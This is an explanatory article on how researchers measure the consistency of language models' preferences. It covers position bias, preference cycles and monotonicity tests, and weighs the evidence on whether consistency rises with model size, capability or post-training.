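# When larger or more heavily trained language models are no more consistent in their preferences

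## What does it mean for a language model's preferences to be consistent?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. If a user asks a model to choose between two public policies, it will usually name one, and researchers treat the pattern of many such choices as the model's preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use the word to mean only that the choices look as if they came from a preference ordering, whatever goes on inside the model, so it doesn't imply wants or feelings.

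Preference consistency is the degree to which a model's choices agree with one another across repeats, rewordings, orders of presentation, answer formats and related options. It matters for predicting a model's choices in new cases from its earlier ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that consistency rises as models grow larger and more capable. Several other studies have compared smaller models with larger ones, or lightly trained models with heavily trained ones, and found no increase or even a decrease. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "consistency" for many different measurements.

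### How researchers obtain a preference

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, questions that make it pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, labeled A and B, and tell the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The options include a national carbon tax in the United States and, in a separate set of policy proposals, abolition of the federal death penalty.

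A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because a model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question ten times at temperature 1.0, then swap the two options and ask it ten more times. The carbon tax's win probability is the share of all answers that choose it, so 14 out of 20 gives 0.7. A model's decisiveness is how far such probabilities are from 0.5. A decisive model can still be inconsistent, because its firm choices may contradict each other.

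### The kinds of consistency

The simplest test of consistency is to ask the model the same question again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this test-retest reliability and warns that it is still needed at temperature 0, because rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can both change an answer. At higher temperatures, answers can vary a lot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly pick the better of two texts at temperature 1.0, and about one verdict in seven changed on a re-run. Roughly a third of the 29 questions never produced a change, while for each model eight questions did so more than 20 percent of the time.

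Swapping the options tests for position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it stands in the question. Suppose a model answers "A" whatever the policies are. Ask it ten times with the carbon tax as option A and ten times with the carbon tax as option B, and set it beside two other imaginary models:

| How the model answers | Picks the carbon tax when it is option A | Picks the carbon tax when it is option B | Win probability of the carbon tax |
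|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.5 |
| At random | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Always the carbon tax | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

A model that always answers "A" makes the same choice each time the options appear in the same order, but reverses its choice when they are swapped. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5, the same as for random answers, so a researcher who looks only at the average will record the model as indifferent.

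Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same letter in both orders, it is often indifferent between the options. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Indifference is a persuasive explanation for that pair, because the model stuck to one letter just where the two options were close in value. They also note that a single scale of values fits many models' choices better after averaging over both orders. This is weaker evidence, because averaging would improve the fit just as well if the preference for one letter were a meaningless habit.

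*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's bias towards certain option letters, which may simply be more common in text, from a bias towards certain positions, such as the last in the list. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, it is disputed which bias dominates, but in either case reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's online interface. The problem also extends beyond two-way choices. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), models had severe trouble keeping the same answers to questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality when the answer options were reversed.

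Newer and larger models show less position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to exam questions through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy changed. With direct answers and no worked examples, the gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 percentage points for a small Qwen3 model and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no bias. But this improvement may not carry over to preferences, because a capable model can recognise the right answer to an exam question in any position, while a choice between two policies has no comparable right answer.

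*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) defines the kinds of consistency that involve changing the question. Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer when only the wording changes, for instance from "Should the United States adopt a carbon tax?" to "In your view, ought the country to tax carbon?" Topic consistency means giving compatible answers to different questions on one topic, such as whether a carbon tax is fair and whether Congress should pass one. Some disagreement between answers on the same topic is reasonable. The paper gives the example of a person who opposes euthanasia morally but not legally.

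An elicitation format is the way a researcher asks for a preference. If a model is consistent across formats and answers "yes" to the carbon tax, it also argues for the tax in a free-form answer. To measure disagreement, Moore and colleagues take the model's probabilities for support and opposition under each version of a question, find the distribution closest to all of them, and average the distances to it. They measure distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Identical answers score zero, and with two possible answers a complete switch from support to opposition scores about 0.46.

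Formats that ask for amounts of money allow a stricter comparison. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give a model a description of a person's tastes and ask for the most that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They ask separately what price change would leave the person indifferent between two offers. By the same test, a model that values the carbon tax at $300 a year to a household and abolition of the death penalty at $200 should put the difference at $100 when asked directly. Averaging many calls removes chance variation from both sides, so any remaining gap is a lasting disagreement between the formats.

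A model can make the same choice when retested and still change its choice when the dilemma is rewritten. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026), a single-author working paper, tested eight models at temperature 0 on conflicts between values. On a retest three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Across five versions of one dilemma, all five choices agreed in only 57.4 to 69.2 percent of cases. Five answers are less likely to all match than two, but that explains only part of the gap. If choices varied across versions only as much as the least repeatable model's did on the retest, all five would agree in about 80 percent of cases. A more serious reservation is that the models wrote a new story for each version. The stories differed in more than wording, so some of the changed choices may have been sensible responses to different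 circumstances.

A preference cycle takes at least three options. A model might pick a carbon tax over abolishing the death penalty, abolishing the death penalty over free community college, and free community college over a carbon tax. These choices violate transitivity, the rule that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Chawla and colleagues found a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices on dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

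A low cycle rate doesn't by itself show that a model's preferences are consistent. A model that chose at random between the options in every pair would produce a cycle in only one triple out of four, on average. A model that always answered "A" would produce none if the researcher listed the options in every pair according to one fixed order, since its choices would reproduce that order. Many studies therefore also check how well the choices fit a random utility model, which gives each option a hidden score plus random noise.

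Strict monotonicity requires that improving an option never makes it win less often. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) write seven versions of an option, from least to most attractive, and pair each one with the same rival. For the carbon tax, the versions might differ in how far the tax cuts emissions. The seven win rates must satisfy p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ p7. A model with rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 0.55, below the fourth, even though the rates would still rise overall.

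This requirement is much harder to meet than recognising the better version. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 agreed with the intended ranking 99.0 percent of the time when it compared two versions of one option directly, but only 41.3 percent of its seven-step sequences against outside rivals were monotone. The test also has a weakness, because a flat sequence passes it, so the always-"A" model, at 0.5 on every step, would get a perfect score.

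### Base models, post-training and reasoning settings

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, feedback from people or other AI systems, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A reasoning setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Ajayi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at both "none" and "high". Comparing base models with assistants requires care because a base model may continue writing the question instead of answering it. Researchers avoid this by reading the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B". Ajayi and colleagues did this for the base version of GLM-4.5 but collected forced-choice answers from their other models, so a gap between that base model and the rest could be partly due to the difference in method. Moore and colleagues avoided this difference by using letter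 probabilities for both base models and assistants.

### Trends and levels

A trend finding compares the consistency of models that differ in size, capability, post-training or reasoning. A level finding shows how inconsistent some models are without comparing them on any of these dimensions. Ford and colleagues report a level finding for six models, and Lee reports one for eight models from seven companies.

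Suppose a developer releases a model in four sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The invented figures below show the percentage of policy pairs for which each model picks the same policy in both orders.

| Pattern | 1 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising consistency | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Null result | 79 | 81 | 80 | 80 |
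| Rise with one reversal | 50 | 72 | 63 | 80 |
| Inverse scaling | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| U-shaped change | 85 | 70 | 65 | 80 |

A null result is a finding of no detectable change in consistency across the models. If the developer tested only 100 pairs per model, two scores near 80 percent would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the developer could easily miss a real but modest rise. A reversal is a comparison in which the larger or more trained model is less consistent, like the drop from 72 to 63 in a series that otherwise climbs. In inverse scaling, consistency falls steadily across the whole range of sizes. In a U-shaped change, it falls and then recovers. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, call the opposite shape, a rise followed by a fall, an inverted U.

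The last column is the same in every row. A researcher who tested only the largest model would find that it contradicts itself on a fifth of the pairs, but could not tell which row the result came from. That result refutes the claim that strong models are free of contradictions, but the researcher needs the same measurement on weaker models to identify a trend.

Trends measured over a narrow range of models can also mislead. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested a larger model, Google's PaLM 540B, on eleven tasks that had won prizes for showing inverse scaling. Four still showed inverse scaling, six had become U-shaped and one improved throughout. The tasks mostly measured accuracy rather than preferences, but extrapolating from smaller models poses the same problem for both. McKenzie and colleagues caution that ranking models from different families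 by training compute can mislead, because families differ in how much data they use for a given model size.

Even within one model family, the wording of the prompt can change how consistency varies with size. In the exam-question data of Li and colleagues, Qwen3 models of 1.7, 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters had accuracy gaps between positions of 15.3, 6.6, 7.8 and 12.1 points when they answered directly, so consistency improved and then worsened. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the gap narrowed with each increase in size, from 5.1 to 5.0, 2.9 and then 2.7 points. The largest model differs from the other three in architecture as well as size.

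## What is the evidence that consistency rises with capability?

The strongest form of the claim is that as language models become more capable, they increasingly choose as if they had a single ranking of outcomes. They choose more firmly and produce fewer preference cycles, and a ranking fitted to some of their choices predicts the others more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues reported all three trends in February 2025. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also found firmer choices and fewer cycles in more capable models, using newer models that had to carry out the tasks they picked.

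This is good evidence that the measures improve with capability, but weaker evidence that capable models have better-ordered preferences, because a model that followed the same ranking more firmly would also improve on all three.

### Choices between hypothetical outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others to the world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The researchers report results for 5 proprietary models and 18 open ones, which anyone can download, although an appendix lists 28 open models. The open models range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. All the models are chat models, so the study can't show how post-training affects consistency. The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice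 exam questions.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues ask each model about roughly 9,000 of them, or 7 percent. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fit a provisional scale of values to the answers. Then they add pairs whose outcomes are close together on that scale and have had few comparisons, and fit the scale again. Each model answers 20 times per pair, or about 180,000 times in total.

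The scale is a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the noise follows a bell curve. The probability that the language model picks outcome x over outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ(x) is the average value of x, and σ²(x) is its variance, or how much the value changes from one draw to the next. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and 2 gives 98 percent. Suppose the carbon tax has an average value of 0.9 and a σ of 0.3, and abolition of the death penalty has an average of 0.4 and a σ of 0.4. The difference in averages is 0.5, and dividing it by √(0.09 + 0.16), which is also 0.5, gives a gap of 1, so the carbon tax should win 84 percent of the time.

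Each outcome has two numbers, μ and σ, so 1,000 numbers have to fit about 9,000 win probabilities. They cannot fit some patterns, such as a preference cycle, because the outcome with the higher μ must win more than half the time. The researchers also leave some pairs out of the fitting and count how often the scale predicts the outcome that the language model chose more often.

### The trends

The correlations below are between each measure and MMLU scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations for confidence and cycles come from the first version of the paper. The correlation for held-out accuracy comes from the later conference version, which also compares GPT-4o with a program that answers "A" or "B" at random.

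| Measure | Correlation with MMLU | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (share of answers for the more popular outcome) | 0.80 | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Log probability of a preference cycle | −0.79 | −0.484 | −1.61 |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0.76 | 50.3% | 92.0% |

Random answers score 58.7 percent for confidence because 20 coin flips rarely split exactly 10–10. GPT-4o is far from random on every measure, which is the most secure result in the table.

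The cycle figures are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues write that the probability of a cycle falls below 1 percent in the largest models. But GPT-4o's log probability of −1.61 is about 2.5 percent in base 10, the base on their graph, and 20 percent with natural logarithms, so GPT-4o is above 1 percent either way. The random program's −0.484 is 33 percent in base 10, but coin flips should give 25 percent. The direction of the trend doesn't depend on these numbers, but I would not rely on the exact rates.

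The correlations are strong, but they allow for exceptions. MMLU scores account for a little over half of the variation in held-out accuracy between models. If the 23 models were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.50 to 0.89, but many of them share a model family, which widens the uncertainty. MMLU also uses lettered options, so a small model that handles these badly would score lower on it and look inconsistent in forced choices, whatever its preferences were.

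Several further tests make it less likely that the trend is a quirk of one question format. If a model weighs outcomes by their probability, it should value a 50 percent chance of $100 at the average of its values for $100 and for nothing. The gap between the model's actual value for the gamble and that average shrinks as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −0.91 in the first version by Mazeika and colleagues and −0.87 in the conference version. However, the gap may shrink because more capable models are also better at handling probabilities.

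The researchers also asked models open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer matched the option that ranked highest in the model's forced choices. The match rate correlates at 0.87 with MMLU scores and passes 60 percent in the largest models, though even these often name an option they ranked lower.

In a third test, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on three Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These probes are simple formulas that predict a model's scale of values from its internal activity. They did little better than chance on the smallest model and nearly matched the ordinary fitted scale on the largest. Larger models' scales also resemble one another more closely, which random answers could not produce.

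In wording checks reported in the appendices, the researchers also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. The fitted values stayed highly correlated throughout. The values could still differ when a model played the part of different politicians. Those for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The wording checks cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, however, so they can't establish a trend. Two scales can also be highly correlated even if many individual choices change, especially between outcomes of similar value.

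### What averaging does to position bias

All these results depend on averaging over both orders of presentation. Suppose a model picks the carbon tax 80 percent of the time when it is option A and 60 percent when it is option B. The average is 70 percent, which removes the bias exactly if the option listed first always gains ten points. But if a model always answers "A", the average is 50 percent for every pair, so averaging also hides any preference the model has.

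Leading models have such habits too. GPT-4o tends to answer "A", and Mazeika and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B" when it had no firm preference. The habit becomes rarer as models grow, and averaging turns this decline into a rise in confidence. If the habit expresses indifference, as the researchers argue, larger models really are indifferent less often. But the confidence trend would look the same if the habit were meaningless in some small models and concealed preferences they already had.

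### How firmer choices reduce cycles

Cycle rates also depend on decisiveness, even though a cycle is a plain contradiction. A triad, or group of three options, contains three pairs, and either option in a pair can be chosen, so there are eight possible sets of choices. Two of the eight are cycles, so coin flips produce cycles in 25 percent of triads.

Now suppose a model ranks a carbon tax above abolishing the death penalty, and abolition above free community college. In each pair it follows this ranking with probability q. One cycle occurs when it follows the ranking in the two neighboring pairs but picks community college over the carbon tax, which has probability q × q × (1 − q). The cycle in the other direction has probability (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q. Together they come to

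q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

| How often the model follows its ranking in each pair | Share of triads with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1% |

The ranking is the same in every row, so greater decisiveness alone can lower the cycle rate from 21 percent to 1 percent. Real models follow a ranking less consistently when the two options are close, but the same reasoning applies.

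However, decisiveness without a ranking can't produce a low cycle rate. A model that made a firm but arbitrary choice in every pair would have cycles in 25 percent of triads. So a rate of 1 or 2 percent is strong evidence that a model's choices have an order, but it doesn't show that a smaller model with a higher rate lacks one.

Held-out accuracy has the same weakness. If a model follows its ranking in 60 percent of its answers, even a perfectly recovered ranking will predict only about 81 percent of the winners, counting a tie as half, because chance will often make the wrong outcome the more popular one in a sample of 20. If the model follows it in 90 percent of answers, the figure is almost 100 percent. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues used cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that depends even more directly on decisiveness. Perfect predictions score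 0.69 on pairs that split evenly and 0.33 on pairs that split 90–10. The researchers later switched to accuracy, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The cycle rate also depends on the number of answers per pair. A model that follows its ranking 70 percent of the time has cycles in 21 percent of triads if the researcher takes one answer per pair, but in only about 3 percent with the majority of 20 answers. Cycle rates from studies that sample differently are therefore not comparable.

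### Choices with a task attached

Wang and colleagues have 20 models from 10 companies do what they choose, which answers the objection that a language model's choice between a kayak and lower global poverty has no consequences. They measure capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, because many newer models score close to the maximum on MMLU. The models' scores range from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

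In one experiment, the model sees two questions, writes on the first line which one it prefers to answer, and then answers it. The set includes 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and 20 synthetic questions designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything. Each model sees 900 pairs. In another experiment, the model chooses between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, and starts work on one. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, or pieces of words, but the model isn't told this before it chooses.

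They fit a Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian one but uses a logistic curve. It has a separate term, α, for position bias. When question i comes first, the probability that the model picks it over question j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(i) − β(j) + α))

where β(i) and β(j) are the scores of the two questions. When i comes second, α counts against it. To calculate preference strength, the researchers set α aside and take the average distance of the fitted probabilities from 50 percent. They calculate cycle rates from the model's actual choices, with position bias left in.

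On the Quora set, capability correlates at −0.67 with the logarithm of the cycle rate and at 0.51 with preference strength. On the GDPval tasks, its correlation with preference strength is 0.55. The pattern also holds when the capability index is replaced with any of six other measures, including release date and scores on hard science questions. With these measures, the cycle-rate correlation ranges from −0.64 to −0.82 on Quora and from −0.41 to −0.63 on GDPval.

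But position bias accounts for some of the cycle trend. The researchers randomize which question comes first, so a model that always picks the first one is in effect flipping a coin, and produces cycles in about a quarter of triads. The two studies treat such a model very differently:

| Measure | Treatment of position | Result for a model that always answers "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in Mazeika and colleagues | Average of both orders | 50%, the lowest possible |
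| Strength in Wang and colleagues | Separate term, then set aside | Close to zero |
| Cycle rate in Wang and colleagues | Random order, bias left in | About 25% |

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose position bias was large enough to decide at least 76 percent of otherwise even choices. On the Quora questions, the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60 with 14 models, although the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation weakened to −0.25 with 13 models, which chance could easily produce. With so few models, this result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a modest positive one. Even so, the GDPval cycle trend rests largely on models with a strong position bias.

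The researchers prefer the results with all models included, because they count a contradiction the same way whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting values. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do. But the results without the biased models are more relevant to the claim that capable models have better-ordered values, and those results are mixed.

Position bias also doesn't decline smoothly with size. On the Quora questions, the estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B would pick the second of two equally attractive questions about 60 percent of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first about 94 percent of the time. The larger model was also more biased on GDPval. The two releases differ in more than size, however.

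Models that reason before they answer had less than half as much position bias on the Quora questions as models that don't, and about a quarter as much on GDPval. The reasoning models are also more capable on average, with a mean index score of about 42, compared with 26 for the others. With 20 models, it is hard to separate the effect of general capability from the effect of reasoning.

### Other replications

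Newer models are also highly consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted scales of how seven models value religions, animals, countries and policies. The scales predicted between 88.9 and 100 percent of held-out choices, with a mean of 94.4 percent. This shows that consistency is high, but it is little evidence that consistency rises with capability, because the models hardly differ. Their averages all lie between 93.4 and 95.6 percent, and even a model with 9 billion parameters averaged 93.6 percent.

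Wang and colleagues, however, cite a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. Ajayi and colleagues applied their monotonicity test to a subset of the original outcome statements and concluded that current models are less coherent than earlier work suggested.

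## Do larger models keep their preferences in order when an option is made better or worse?

In the most direct test so far, larger models didn't reliably keep their preferences in order when an option was made better or worse. Ajayi and colleagues found that the largest of three GPT-5.4 models did so less often than the middle one, and that two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did so more often than both. But the result depends heavily on one model family, and a model that doesn't react to improvements would still get a perfect score on the test.

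Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices within a fixed list of outcomes agree with one another. Ajayi and colleagues changed the outcomes instead. A model may have hardly any preference cycles on a fixed list but still choose inconsistently when an option on it is improved.

### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote gradually better and worse versions of each. They left out outcomes that either happen or don't, such as the abolition of the Electoral College, and outcomes with no agreed direction of improvement, such as growth in the number of Hindus. They also left out sums of money, where the right order is hardest to dispute, because they wanted to vary quality rather than quantity.

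Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome, and the researchers revised some of them by hand. Together with the original, the versions form a ladder of seven steps. In the happiness ladder, every feeling lasts ten minutes:

| Step | What a person feels |
|---|---|
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness |
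| 4 (original) | Happiness |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness |
| 6 | Happiness equal to the best moments of their life |
| 7 | Happiness more intense than ever before |

GPT-5.5 then checked 146 candidate ladders. A ladder stayed in only if GPT-5.5 agreed with its order in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons between two steps and sorted all seven steps correctly after a shuffle. GPT-5.5 also judged each move up the ladder ten times, checking whether anything changed apart from the intended property. This check was lenient, because a ladder failed only if GPT-5.5 called at least four of its six moves "suspect" all ten times. Only 9 of the 146 ladders had six clearly clean moves, but 100 passed all the checks.

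Ajayi and colleagues use the happiness ladder for their own example of a failure. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from Z.ai, chose between each step of the ladder and saving one alligator from death. It chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. But the wording also changes in other ways at both points. Step 4 is a bare sentence, while its neighbors spell out how the feeling compares with the person's usual moods, and step 7 adds laughter and tears. The model may therefore have reacted to the wording rather than contradicted itself about happiness.

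Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 audited them, so for now they reflect two language models' ideas of what is better. That could favor Opus 4.6, although GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored slightly higher with reasoning off. GPT-5.5's auditing should, if anything, have helped the related GPT-5.4 models, but they did badly. It would help to know whether people put the steps in the same order, which Ajayi and colleagues propose to study.

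### Measuring the curves

The model compares every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements. It makes each choice 20 times, ten in each order, so one seven-step ladder takes 4,200 answers. The seven win rates against one statement form a curve, and each model has 3,000 curves.

Strict monotonicity, which forbids any fall in the win rate as the option improves, is hard to meet because a curve fails if any of its six moves goes the wrong way. If each move went the right way 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, 74 percent of curves would pass. At 90 percent, only 53 percent would. A fall creates a preference cycle only when it crosses 0.5, so that the rival loses to the worse version but beats the better one. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 breaks the rule, but the model still prefers both versions to the rival.

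Ajayi and colleagues therefore add two less strict measures. One uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction. Isotonic R² is the share of the variation in win rates that this curve explains. If the win rates are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9, the closest rising curve replaces 0.6 and 0.55 with their average, 0.575, and keeps the other five. R² is then 0.997, even though the original win rates fail the strict test. The researchers use either a rising or a falling curve, whichever fits better, so win rates that move entirely in the wrong direction can also score 1.

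The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether a curve rises overall. It compares every answer at a higher step with every answer at a lower step, for 8,400 comparisons per curve. It counts the comparisons in which the better version won and the worse version lost, with each tie counting as half. Chance would give 4,200 on average. The curve with one dip gives 5,460, more than five standard deviations above that average. A curve's rise is significant if chance would produce a count at least as high as the curve's less than 5 percent of the time.

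| Shape of the curve | Strictly monotone? | Isotonic R² | Significant rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise from 0.2 to 0.9 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| The same rise with one small dip | No | 0.997 | Yes |
| Flat at 0.5 | Yes | Undefined | No |
| Steady fall from 0.9 to 0.2 | No | 1 | No |

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test treats the 20 answers at each step as independent, but Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where ten answers to the same question in the same order should be nearly identical. If a model rejected the ladder option every time except in one of the two orders at step 7, the test would put this rise almost five standard deviations above chance, although the ten changed answers are effectively one. A significant result is therefore weaker evidence of a rise than it appears, and a curve without a significant result probably doesn't rise at all.

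### Does order improve with size?

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, nine with reasoning off and seven with it on. These are the results with reasoning off:

| Model | Strictly monotone curves | Isotonic R² | Curves with a significant rise | Direct comparisons in the intended order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 0.957 | 79.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.930 | 63.5% | 98.8% |
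| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 71.9% | 0.965 | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.893 | 81.5% | 95.9% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | 0.916 | 83.6% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% | Not measured |

The three GPT-5.4 models provide the only size comparison within a family. The share of monotone curves more than doubles from Nano to Mini, then drops by 12.8 percentage points in the standard model. Mini also beats the standard model when both reason first. Isotonic R² puts the three models in the same order, as does a test in which the researchers used the step number and the rival to predict held-out choices.

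The standard model did best of the three in direct comparisons, so its low score can't come from failing to identify the better version.

The gap between Mini and the standard model is probably not due to chance, but it is less certain than it would be with 3,000 independent curves per model, because the curves come from only 100 ladders. In the worst case, where all 30 curves from a ladder pass or fail together, the gap would be about 1.8 standard errors. The evidence should be stronger than that, because curves from the same ladder won't always pass or fail together and both models faced the same ladders.

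Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that Mini leads because of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model might learn a more consistent version of the larger one's values, because it learns from the larger model's answers rather than from the conflicting text the larger model was trained on. This is plausible, but the researchers have no direct evidence for it, and they don't show that OpenAI distilled Mini from the standard model. Nano is smaller still, and if OpenAI distilled it too, distillation didn't keep it from scoring lowest of the three. A proper test would train two models of the same size, one with distillation and one without.

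The researchers point out that distillation also complicates any comparison by size. If a small model inherits orderly preferences from a large one, its high score doesn't show that small models develop such preferences on their own.

Comparing models from different families shows that capability alone doesn't determine how often a model's curves are monotone. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest capability score of 20 models and GPT-5.4 tied for the highest. With reasoning off, 60.0 percent of Llama's curves on the ladders were monotone, compared with 41.3 percent of GPT-5.4's.

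However, the exceptions all involve one family. Among the other models, the two small assistants score 58.2 and 60.0 percent, and the three much larger ones score between 71.9 and 79.5 percent. The data therefore fit a general rise with size, with GPT-5.4 as an exception. They also fit no relation at all, since these five models come from five companies and differ in many ways besides size. Ajayi and colleagues report a trend, which they say isn't decisive. Their results are good evidence that a larger model can be less orderly, but weak evidence that size generally makes no difference.

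### When a flat curve passes

The strict test can pass flat curves, which matters most for Opus 4.6, whose average curves Ajayi and colleagues describe as notably flat. With reasoning off, 76.0 percent of its curves were monotone, but only 63.5 percent had a significant rise, the lowest share of the nine models. If both percentages cover the same 3,000 curves, at least 12.5 percent of them passed the test without a significant rise.

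The problem extends beyond Opus 4.6. Across the 16 configurations, the share of monotone curves correlates at −0.54 with the share of curves that rise significantly, so models that look more orderly on the strict test tend to respond less often to improvements.

Some flat curves are reasonable. If an option is far better than its rival, a model with firm and orderly preferences will choose it every time at all seven steps, which produces a flat line at 1. Other flat curves may reflect insensitivity. Opus 4.6 can tell the steps apart, since it put them in the intended order in 98.8 percent of direct comparisons, but it may give the difference little weight when it sees only one version next to an unrelated rival.

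Other models show a similar insensitivity when they rate sums of money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had ten models rate how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated one outcome at a time, the strength of their ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37, depending on the model. At a power of 0.37, doubling the money strengthens the rating by 29 percent. For GPT-4o-mini the power was at most 0.03, which gives an increase of at most about 2 percent. The usual estimate for people is 0.88, which gives 84 percent, though it comes from choices rather than ratings. Ratings of small sums may not carry over to choices between outcomes, but these results make it more plausible that some of the flat ladder curves reflect insensitivity.

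A better score would count only the curves that are monotone and also rise. Ajayi and colleagues don't report one, but their percentages set limits on it:

| Model, reasoning off | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 61.5% | 71.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 58.6% | 79.1% |
| Ministral 3B | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 63.5% |
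| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 18.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 11.4% | 25.3% |

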